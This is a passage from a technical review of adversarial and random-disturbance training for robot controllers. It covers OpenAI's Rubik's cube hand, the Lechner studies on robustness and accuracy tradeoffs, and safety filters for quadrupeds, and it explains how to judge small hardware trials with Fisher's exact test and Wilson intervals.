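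Policies can achieve high success rates under interference without training against an adversary. The policies in *RL-100* (2025) trained only in undisturbed conditions, yet succeeded in 96% of trials on average when people pulled, pushed or tapped the objects. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 60%, because the two studies used different tasks and neither measured the forces. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a robot hand resumed driving a screw after someone dragged its fingers away or turned the screwdriver backwards. Training had included neither disturbance, but the paper gives no success rate for these tests.

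Random forces can also be made more demanding without an adversary. *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) changes the force a little at each step and keeps it within fixed bounds:

$$F_t = \text{clip}(F_{t-1} + \Delta F_t,\ F_{\min},\ F_{\max})$$

Independent random forces mostly cancel out over time, but forces that are correlated over time can build up in one direction and stay there for a while, much as the weight of a tilted tool does.

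For heavy loads, estimating the disturbance may work better than training on many examples of it. *IMPACT* (2026) models the payload and compensates for it. In simulation, it was trained only with a 0.2 kg object but outperformed a policy trained on demonstrations with objects of 0.1 to 8 kg. Its hardware tests used dumbbells of 2.5 and 5 kg.

### An adversary in the robot's other arm

Pinto, Davidson and Gupta used an adversary on a real robot in *Supervision via Competition* (2016), the year before their method for simulated walkers. A two-armed Baxter robot learned to pick up objects with one arm. Whenever a grasp succeeded, a second network tried to break it, at first by choosing one of 15 ways to shake the gripper. In a later phase, the network chose one of 36 grips for the other arm to use to snatch the object.

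A grasp that fails gets a training score of 0. A grasp that succeeds gets

$$y = 1 - \alpha\,\max_u p(u)$$

where $p(u)$ is the adversary's estimate of the chance that action $u$ will dislodge the object, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and the best attack had an 80% chance, the grasp would score 0.6. The grasping network thus learns to prefer firm grips to lucky ones.

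The robot then tried to lift ten new objects 30 cm off the table, ten times each:

| Training | Weak grip | Full grip with rubber fingers |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
| Shaking | 58% | 80% |
| Shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

More data can't explain the gain, because the network without an adversary trained on 56,000 grasp attempts, while the others trained on about 50,000. With the full grip and both adversaries, the robot did better on five objects and equally well on four, but its successes with a hand tool fell from ten to six.

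These tests show that training against an adversary can improve ordinary performance, but because nobody shook or snatched the objects, they don't show how the robot copes with unseen disturbances. The study used a trained adversary and real hardware, but no explicit constraint.

### The Rubik's cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. They used automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single simulated environment and widens the range of each physical parameter as the policy improves. The algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its range and averages the policy's performance over 240 runs. It extends the range if the average is high enough and shrinks it if too low. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s².

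This method can only vary what the simulator models. To cover other effects, Akkaya and colleagues added an adversary that never learns. It is a neural network with random weights, drawn afresh for each run, which reads the positions of the fingertips and the cube. Its output $a_{\text{adv}}$ is mixed into the policy's action:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adv}}$$

It also applies forces and torques to every piece of the cube. The disturbance is arbitrary, but within a run the same situation always produces the same disturbance.

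Akkaya and colleagues also tried a trained adversary, but the random networks led to better transfer between simulated environments. They believe the variety of disturbances mattered more than their strength. The result counts against trained adversaries, but they published no figures for the comparison and did not repeat it on the real hand. On the G1 humanoid, by contrast, the policy trained with learned attacks outperformed the one trained with random disturbances on every real terrain.

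A full scramble of the cube takes 43 moves, counting face turns and flips of the whole cube. In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy completed at least half of them six times and all of them twice. The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, covered the hand with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several moves in each case.

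These disturbances were clearly different in kind from those in training. But the researchers did not count successes or drops, so how much worse the hand performed is unknown. The policy also had no explicit constraint, only a penalty of 20 points for dropping the cube, compared with a reward of 5 for each completed move.

The simulations show more about what happens after a disturbance. In 10,000 runs, Akkaya and colleagues disabled a random joint after the tenth flip. The chance of failure jumped, then gradually fell as the policy, which has a memory, adapted to the disabled joint.

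An easier task, turning a plain block, revealed how poorly simulated scores can predict real ones:

| Policy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, original hand | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Same policy, modified hand and new simulator | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 |

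The last two policies were trained for the same amount of time and differed only in their training environments. They did about equally well in simulation, but one had five times as many successes on hardware. The earlier policy did much worse after the team modified the hand, even though nobody was interfering with it. Ordinary changes to a machine can evidently harm a policy's performance as much as a deliberate disturbance.

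### Added weights on two pendulums

Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, tested changed masses directly. Their machines were a cart that balances a pole and a pendulum on a rotating arm. Instead of training a second network, they calculated the worst disturbance from the policy's own value function $V(x)$, which estimates future reward from state $x$. For a disturbance of size $\alpha$ that acts on the state, the answer is

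$$\xi = -\alpha\,\frac{\nabla V(x)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|}$$

This pushes the machine in the direction that reduces its expected reward fastest. Similar formulas cover false sensor readings, disturbed motor commands and wrong physical parameters.

*Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021) tested its policy on real machines with weights attached. To imitate a lighter pendulum, the researchers put the weights on the opposite side of the pivot. The policy was more robust to these changes than both a policy trained by the same method without an adversary and standard deep reinforcement learning. This is good hardware evidence for worst-case training, although the adversary was computed instead of learned, and the researchers measured reward without setting an explicit limit that the policy could violate.

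### A wheeled robot that follows a person

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known argument against adversarial training for robots. It is based on a four-wheeled carrier robot with two neural networks. One uses camera images to recognize gestures that switch the robot on or off. The other turns a laser scan into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "forward", so that the robot follows a person at a distance of about one meter.

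Both networks learned from labeled examples, not by reinforcement learning. Adversarial training changes each example $x_i$ in the most harmful way within a small distance $\varepsilon$, while its correct label $y_i$ stays the same:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\ \max_{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(y_i, f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i))$$

Here $L$ measures the error of the network $f_\theta$. For the camera, $\varepsilon$ was 1 or 2 steps on a brightness scale of 256, too little for a person to notice. For the laser, Lechner and colleagues replaced these small neighborhoods with whole regions of possible scans in which an obstacle is less than 20 cm ahead. The network must never command forward movement in response to these scans. To enforce this, training calculates an upper bound on the network's worst error. Higher safety levels cover more scans.

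They distinguish three kinds of error. A transient error is an isolated mistake surrounded by correct outputs, such as one misread image. A systematic error affects all inputs. A conditional error is concentrated in one region of the inputs, such as scans taken while driving forward.

They tested each network in seven scenarios on the real robot:

| Network | Training | Accuracy on held-out data | Result on the robot |
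|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Standard | 98.4% | 2 gestures misread |
| Gestures | $\varepsilon = 1$ | 92.8% | 2 gestures misread |
| Gestures | $\varepsilon = 2$ | 71.9% | 18 gestures misread |
| Following | Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios passed |
| Following | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Following | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Following | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

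The gesture errors were spread across scenarios, which is consistent with their being transient. At safety levels 1 and 2, the following network failed only while moving forward, close to the edge of the forbidden region. It had apparently generalized its avoidance of that region to scans where driving forward was correct.

The network with standard training passed every scenario, but a small change to the laser scan could make it command forward movement with a large object 10 cm ahead. The other networks were immune to such attacks. At levels 1 and 2, however, the guarantee of immunity covers only scans in which every other laser reading is 3 m or less, so a single beam through an open door could put the robot outside it.

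With $\varepsilon = 2$, the gesture network classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, about as many as random guessing among three gestures would. Lechner and colleagues had retrained only its last few layers. The 18 errors may therefore reflect a failed training run more than a loss of accuracy inherent to robust training.

Their theorem doesn't settle the matter either. It states that, under certain assumptions, the expected error is no larger inside the safety regions than outside them, but it doesn't compare these errors with those of a network trained in the standard way. The case therefore depends on the experiments, where the drop from seven scenarios to none is hard to dismiss.

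### The 2022 follow-up

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, trained 456 models to see whether larger networks and better training methods would remove the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with adversarial training. They used a driving simulator and recorded data, and ran no new trials on a physical robot. They conclude that the loss still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

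The published gesture results don't show a ratio of that size:

| Gesture network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 4$ | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Largest vision transformer | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| Largest vision transformer | Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 8$, weights also disturbed | 88.9% | 89.7% |

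ResNet50 lost 25 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gained 75 under attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Lechner and colleagues make a different, more modest claim, comparing the loss with the few points gained from the newer methods. The tradeoff can still be bad, since a robot processes ordinary images all day and may never be attacked.

The largest vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, lost no ordinary accuracy. But this robust network was still about five points less accurate than a smaller transformer with standard training, which reached 94.1%. The earlier robot trials suggested that gesture control needs more than 90% accuracy.

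The driving results are more relevant to disturbances not seen in training. The networks learned from summer and winter drives, and most of those with standard training completed all 200 simulated test runs in these seasons without leaving the road. Adversarial training made the networks resistant to tiny changes in pixels, but it also made the cars crash more often in autumn and at night, which the training drives had not included.

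### False inputs and real pushes

Both Lechner studies disturb a network's input, whereas most adversaries for walking and flying robots disturb the robot's physics. An attack on an image leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the network has to learn to ignore small differences, some of which may be informative. A push moves the robot and changes the correct action, so training rewards a stronger or earlier reaction. The gesture network also had only 1,825 training images, and the network trained to follow had 2,705 scans, while a physics simulator can generate new experience throughout training.

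For these reasons, the size of the loss on the wheeled robot is probably little help in predicting the loss for policies trained against pushes. Not every policy trained against false readings loses that much either, since the retrained ANYmal followed speed commands almost as accurately as before. Goel and colleagues likewise report that retraining an arm's policy on deformed objects preserved its performance on the original ones.

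Ordinary performance can still suffer when the adversary acts on the physics. *Taming the Adversary* attributes such losses to adversaries with no restraint on their force. Its own adversary, like the one in the H-infinity experiments, gains from a larger force only if that force does enough extra damage. On a simulated double pendulum, training against this adversary gave the lowest cost of the compared methods at every force tested. It also gave the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of changed masses, though the adversary had never altered the masses.

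The finding about strict safety regions seems most likely to carry over to physical disturbances. The wheeled robot failed more scenarios each time the region grew, and the braking robot with a 79 N bound needed a 10 m margin, both because a rule meant for rare dangers also restricts the robot when it is safe. Engineers can detect this with little effort by running each policy through its ordinary task undisturbed before they start pushing the robot.

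## What small trials, test forces and simulated attacks can show

Most hardware comparisons of robot controllers use ten or twenty trials each, and a person often applies the disturbance by hand. With so few trials, one controller can look better than another by chance. Statistics can help account for chance, but not for a disturbance so weak that a fragile controller looks safe.

### Fisher's exact test

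In the rope trials by Nguyen and colleagues, the Spirit S40 completed 7 of 10 runs without falling when it used the gameplay filter and 4 of 10 when it used the value-based filter. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the choice of filter made no difference.

The 20 runs contained 11 successes. If the filter didn't matter, those successes could have landed on any 11 of the 20 runs, which allows 167,960 equally likely arrangements. The chance that exactly $k$ of them land on the gameplay filter's ten runs is

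$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{11-k}}{\binom{20}{11}}$$

Seven or more land there in 31,060 of the arrangements (18.5%). An equally large gap in favor of the other filter is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if the p-value is below 0.05.

The same calculation gives these results for the S40 and for the terrain trials in which Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial training with domain randomization on the G1 humanoid:

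| Comparison | Successes | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| S40, rope: gameplay filter against value-based filter | 7/10 and 4/10 | 0.37 |
| S40, rope: gameplay filter against no filter | 7/10 and 0/10 | 0.003 |
| S40, uneven ground: gameplay filter against value-based filter | 10/10 and 5/10 | 0.03 |
| G1, stairs | 17/20 and 9/20 | 0.02 |
| G1, slopes | 18/20 and 11/20 | 0.03 |
| G1, gravel (and the same for sand) | 18/20 and 14/20 | 0.24 |
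| G1, grass | 19/20 and 16/20 | 0.34 |
| G1, all five terrains | 90/100 and 64/100 | Below 0.0001 |

A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the two filters are equally good. If their true safe rates were 70% and 40%, a test with ten runs each would give a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in eight. If one filter succeeded in seven runs, the other would have to succeed in at most one to give a p-value that low. Engineers would need about 50 runs per filter for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

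The G1 results have the opposite problem, because testing five terrains gives five chances of getting a low p-value by luck. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.01. No single terrain meets that threshold, but the combined result easily does. The trials are therefore much stronger evidence of a general advantage on rough terrain than of an advantage on any one surface.

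The result also depends on what counts as a trial. The S40 withstood 53 of 56 tugs with the gameplay filter and 22 of 28 with the value-based filter. Treating every tug, rather than every run, as a trial lowers the p-value from 0.37 to about 0.05. But Fisher's test assumes independent trials, and tugs in the same run share a battery charge, a patch of floor and a person's pulling style, so the run is the safer unit. For the same reason, the 120,000 readings in ANYmal's five-minute joint log are far from 120,000 independent trials.

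### What a clean record rules out

A confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For a success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, the 95% Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Seven successes in ten trials give a confidence interval of 40% to 89%, and four in ten give 17% to 69%. The gameplay filter's true safe rate under those rope pulls could therefore be below 50% or close to 90%.

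When no trial fails, a simpler formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails with probability $p$, then $n$ clean trials in a row have probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The S40 crossed the uneven course ten times without a fall, which puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at 26%. The result is therefore consistent with a true fall rate of one in four. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or about 25 hours of testing at five minutes per trial. If one trial fails, the total rises to 473.

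*Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports the loads used in both training and hardware tests, which shows that the test loads were unseen. Training added up to about 1.73 kg to the robot's trunk, and the real robot carried 2.5, 3.8 and 5.9 kg. It completed two passes at each load without falling, at commanded speeds of up to 2 m/s. At 95% confidence, the six passes together are still consistent with a fall rate as high as 39%, and the two at the heaviest load with a rate as high as 78%.

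### Testing one network or a training method

Repeated trials on one robot show how well one trained network works. The same training method produces a different network each time, so a claim about the method also has to account for this variation. Hundreds of trials with a single network can't measure it.

*Taming the Adversary* trained 20 networks per method to balance a simulated double pendulum. Under the strongest test force, networks trained with the paper's own method had an average cost of 7.29 (lower is better), with a standard deviation of 1.20. Those from ordinary adversarial training averaged 8.01, with a standard deviation of 0.91. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen network from the paper's method would do worse than a randomly chosen one from ordinary adversarial training about one time in three.

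Most hardware studies compare only one network per method. The Solo-12 tests instead used four separately trained policies, which is useful because a result that holds for all four is unlikely to depend on a lucky training run.

### Ways to deliver a disturbance

A large number of trials is of little use if nobody knows what hit the robot. The common methods differ in what engineers can measure:

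| Method | What engineers know | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rope with a dynamometer | Force at every moment | Direction, unless a camera tracks the rope |
| Hanging weight | Steady force, 9.8 N per kilogram | Effects of swinging and added inertia |
| Swung or dropped ball | Ball's mass and drop height | How much momentum the robot receives |
| Fan | Wind speed at chosen points | Force on the robot as it moves and tilts |
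| Hand push or kick | Very little without a sensor | Force, duration and point of action |
| Torque added by the robot's own motors | Size and timing | How closely it resembles an outside force |

A force sensor can measure a push made by hand, as with the stick used on Bolt. With a rope, the impulse is the area under the force curve and can't be determined from the peak force alone. A person still has to pull the rope, and people react to what the robot does. *SAC-Loco* used a second quadruped to pull its robot in a separate test of how readily the robot gives way. A machine following a fixed program could probably repeat a pull more consistently than a person can.

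A single number isn't enough to compare these methods. A 4 kg weight pulls with 39 N and delivers an impulse of about 390 N·s in ten seconds, but the robot has time to lean against it. A ball that delivers 50 N·s in a twentieth of a second pushes with an average force of 1,000 N, and the push ends before the robot can take a step.

### Steady loads in *ADAPT*

*ADAPT* shows how a test force can suit one method. It gives a G1 humanoid an estimate of the outside force acting on it. Software predicts how the robot's momentum should change under gravity and its own motor torques, and attributes the remainder to a disturbance $\tau$. The estimate $\hat\tau$ approaches the true value gradually:

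$$\frac{d\hat\tau}{dt} = 3\,(\tau - \hat\tau)$$

With time measured in seconds, the estimate of a steady load reaches 63% of its true size after a third of a second. During a strike lasting a twentieth of a second, it reaches only 14%, and an additional filter slows it further. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate lags during sudden pushes. The tests they measured used steady forces, which give the estimate time to settle.

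The simulated tests pulled the walking robot's torso for ten seconds at a time, with a force of either 40 N, the maximum used in training, or 60 N, which was outside the training range. At both forces, the robot followed its commanded speed and direction better with the estimate than without it. The tests covered eight directions, with ten random seeds for each condition.

The 60 N test was not repeated on the real robot. An operator pulled the robot's torso and shoulder while it stood still, but the force was not measured. In the measured hardware test, the robot walked at two speeds with 1, 2 or 4 kg attached to its right hand.

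The researchers say the 4 kg load is outside the training distribution, but the published numbers aren't enough to check this. The load weighs 39 N, slightly less than the 40 N training maximum. Training also applied forces to the ends of the robot's limbs, and the study gives no separate maximum for those. A hanging mass does differ from a simulated force, because the arm has to accelerate it as well as hold it up.

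Each policy completed three trials per combination of load and speed. Even three successes against three failures would give a p-value of 0.10, so no single combination can be conclusive. More persuasively, the robot drifted less with the force estimate at every load. If it drifted less in all six combinations, chance alone would produce that result about once in 64 times. However, drift isn't a safety limit, and the study doesn't count falls. It also didn't use a trained adversary or an explicit constraint.

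### Ball strikes in *Booster Lab*

In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested sudden impacts on a Booster T1 humanoid. They released a 10 kg ball from a height of 1.3 m and estimate that the ball delivered an impulse of up to about 50 N·s. Photographs show the robot recovering.

A ball that falls 1.3 m reaches 5.05 m/s and carries 50.5 N·s of momentum, so the estimate matches a ball that stops dead on impact. The impulse that the robot actually receives depends on the rebound. For a ball of mass $m$ and speed $v$ that hits a free body of mass $M$ squarely, it is

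$$I = (1+e)\,\frac{mM}{m+M}\,v$$

Here $e$ is 0 if the ball and robot move on together and 1 if the ball bounces off without losing energy. With a 30 kg body, the impulse ranges from 38 to 76 N·s. The drop height is also ambiguous. If 1.3 m is the height above the floor and the ball swings into the robot at 0.8 m, it has fallen half a meter and carries 31 N·s of momentum. Measuring the ball's speed on video just before and after impact would remove most of this uncertainty.

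Even with a better impulse figure, readers couldn't tell whether the strikes were unlike anything in training. Training included pushes that suddenly changed the robot's horizontal velocity, but Chen and colleagues don't give their range. An impulse of 50 N·s changes the velocity of a 30 kg robot by about 1.7 m/s, which readers could compare with that range if it were reported. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many strikes they tried or how another controller performed.

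Chen and colleagues derived the robot's motor limits, including 60 N·m at the knee, from measurements of the motors and built these limits into the simulator. Joint torque and speed during the strikes would have shown whether the robot stayed within them, since a robot can stay upright by briefly overloading a knee.

### Random, human and learned pushes

Even a perfectly measured push may miss a controller's weak point. Shi and colleagues tried four standard kinds of push on a simple simulated ANYmal policy:

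- a constant force of random size and direction
- random forces that changed every two seconds
- forces of maximum size in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a single random impact lasting a fifth of a second

None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary that learned to push within the same range, at most 100 N along each axis, made it fall every time.

If a robot doesn't fall in 1,000 trials, the formula for clean records puts its fall rate below 0.3%. That limit applies to pushes drawn the same way as those in the trials, but not to pushes that someone chooses. More random trials would show little about how the robot handles an attack that random draws almost never produce.

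Timing explains much of the difference between random pushes and a learned adversary. Suppose that toppling the robot takes five pushes in a row, each within the right quarter of all directions. Random pushes would topple it about once in 1,000 attempts. If it takes ten pushes, the chance is about one in a million. A learned adversary reads the robot's state and can choose the right direction each time.

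The comparison with standard pushes also let the adversary change the force at every control step, so some of its advantage may have come from speed alone. The contest with 100 volunteers, only 3 of whom toppled the robot, was fairer in this respect because it limited how often the adversary could change its output. The adversary still won, and the falls it caused were more violent, with an average roll rate of 5.0 rad/s compared with 1.5 to 2.8 rad/s for the three successful volunteers.

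From their own five minutes with a joystick, most volunteers would have concluded that the policy was robust. Operators who kick a real robot a few times are in a similar position, although they may know the robot better than the volunteers did.

Shi and colleagues also used learned attacks to measure robustness in newtons. They trained an adversary on many force limits, with the current limit as an input, then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up. A policy trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than one trained without them, and it withstood still larger forces after retraining against the adversary. Their hardware test with orientation errors only scaled down an attack designed for a larger limit, a weakness this method avoids.

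The force attacks were run only in simulation, but a real robot's own motors might partly reproduce them. *ADAPT* injected known torques at the shoulders, elbow and waist of a real G1 to check the paper's force estimate. Software could apply a learned sequence of such torques with exact timing. This would test the robot's response to disturbed joints but not to a slipping foot, and the added torque would use some of the motors' capacity.

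### Simulated forces above the training bound

A simulator can apply a known force above the adversary's limit thousands of times. In its double pendulum experiment, *Taming the Adversary* limited the adversary's force to 5 in the simulator's units, then removed the adversary and applied constant forces of up to 6.

| Constant test force | Falls with the new method | Falls with the five main alternatives |
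|---|---|---|
| 4, inside the bound | 8% | 54–100% |
| 6, outside the bound | 78% | 87–100% |

The new method is much better inside the bound than outside it. At a force of 6, most runs fail with every method, and the study doesn't determine whether any controller could have balanced the pendulum. The fall rates may therefore reflect the motor's physical limit as well as the quality of the policies.

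The advantage disappeared on an easier task, a single pendulum with a bound of 2.5. At a force of 6, the average cost was 34.1 with the new method, 28.5 with ordinary adversarial training and 28.8 with no disturbance in training. These differences were within the variation between networks. Robustness above the bound evidently depends on the task, and results from two pendulums are weak evidence about how a walking robot would behave.

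What counts as "outside training" can differ between methods. One set of networks trained under random forces drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, which exceed 6 in size in about one step out of 22. These networks had therefore met forces as large as the constant test push of 6, though not constant ones, while the adversarially trained networks had not met forces of that size. On the double pendulum, training with random forces gave lower costs than ordinary adversarial training up to a test force of 2, but the new method did better than both at every force.

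### Two safety filters tested mainly in simulation

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the sudden switch to a fallback policy with a gradual correction. As before, $V(x)$ is the margin that the robot can guarantee in the worst case. Let $Q(x,u,d)$ be the margin that remains guaranteed if it takes action $u$ under disturbance $d$. The filter picks the action closest to the task controller's command that satisfies

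$$\min_d Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta(V(x))$$

The function $\beta$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. If $\beta(V) = 0.9V$, a margin of 10 cm may shrink to no less than 9 cm in one step. The robot therefore starts to correct its course before the margin is gone.

This filter kept a simulated Go2 safe in all 50 trials under learned attacks of up to 50 N. A filter that switches at the last moment did so in 38% of trials, and the task controller alone in 16%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, and 50 trials without a failure put an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate under this attack.

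The attack favored the filter. Finding the worst disturbance at every step would take too long, so the filter uses a trained network to predict it. Oh and colleagues used the same network as the attacker in the test, so the filter could anticipate each push. They had trained this network against many controllers, but they don't report training a fresh adversary against the finished filter. An adversary trained that way against the gameplay filter reduced its safe rate to 3%. The test also stayed within the 50 N bound, and there were no hardware trials.

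The worst disturbance for each filter was computed on a simulated pendulum, which has only two state variables, so an exact search is practical. All 20 runs stayed safe with the new filter, but they also stayed safe with both older filters.

*Winning a Won Game* extends the filter to a task that the robot has to finish. A Go2 must jump a 25 cm gap, land and stay upright. Training first finds the states on the far side from which the robot can remain safe, then learns how to reach them. The researchers ran 1,000 simulated jumps with each of three filters, under learned forces of up to 30 N:

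| What the filter protects | Safe, with 95% interval | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a fall | 85.6% (83.3–87.6%) | 0.7% |
| Reaching the far side safely | 63.4% (60.4–66.3%) | 63.3% |
| Reaching it and staying safe there | 86.9% (84.7–88.9%) | 86.9% |

The filter that only avoids falls is about as safe as the full one, but it almost never gets the robot across. Simulated car races gave a similar result. Both filters were safe in about 98% of races, but the car averaged one overtake per race with the filter that only avoided collisions and 9.6 with the full one.

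The researchers used Wilson intervals and compared the filters with McNemar's test, which is designed for paired trials, such as simulated runs that share a random seed. The test counts only the pairs in which one controller succeeds and the other fails. Few hardware studies of disturbances report intervals or tests of this quality.

The full filter still failed in 13% of simulated jumps under forces within its bound. In theory it should never fail from a state where success is possible, but that guarantee requires exact margins, and the filter learned its margins from simulated experience.

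The hardware evidence is a sequence of photographs in which the real Go2 jumps the gap and stays up. The paper doesn't report how many times the robot attempted the jump, whether anything pushed it, or how it performed with the other filters. The jump shows that the behavior can transfer to hardware, but the 86.9% success rate and its narrow interval apply only to the simulator.

Large improvement factors from simulation need similar care. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains constrained policies to withstand false observations and reports cutting the safety cost under attack by a factor of up to 191. That factor could mean a drop from 191 violations to 1 or from 1.91 to 0.01, so the costs themselves are more useful than the factor.

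### What a trial report needs

Six pieces of information would allow readers to judge a hardware test of a safety limit:

1. **The training bound.** It should use the same units as the test and include the duration and point of action of the training disturbances.
2. **The measured disturbance.** A force curve for every trial is best, with its direction and where it acted. For a ball, the speeds before and after impact will do.
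3. **The logged constraint.** The report should state the limit, how often the robot exceeded it and by how much, particularly in the second or so after each disturbance.
4. **A baseline.** A second controller should face the same disturbances on the same machine, preferably in alternation, so that a warm motor or a worn foot affects both. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* did this for undisturbed walking, with seven adjacent pairs of runs under identical commands.
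5. **The trial count.** It should include every attempt and the number of separately trained networks.
6. **Task success.** In *Turning Safety into Competence*, one defending robot broke no rule in ten trials because it never challenged its opponent.

The hardware tests discussed here differ widely in how much of this they provide:

| Hardware test | Training bound | Disturbance | Constraint | Baseline | Trials | Task result |
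|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, S40 rope pulls | 50 N | Measured | Falls counted | Yes | 10 per controller | Time to reach the goal |
| *ADAPT*, hand loads | Not stated for the hands | Known weights | None | Yes | 3 per condition | Drift from a straight path |
| Chen and colleagues, ball strikes | Not stated | Estimated | Recoveries shown, not counted | No | Not stated | Not stated |
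| *Winning a Won Game*, gap jump | 30 N | None reported | Safe landing shown | No | Not stated | Crossing shown |

Filling in some of the missing entries would require new equipment, but the training bound is already in the simulator's settings, and researchers can get the trial count just by recording every attempt.
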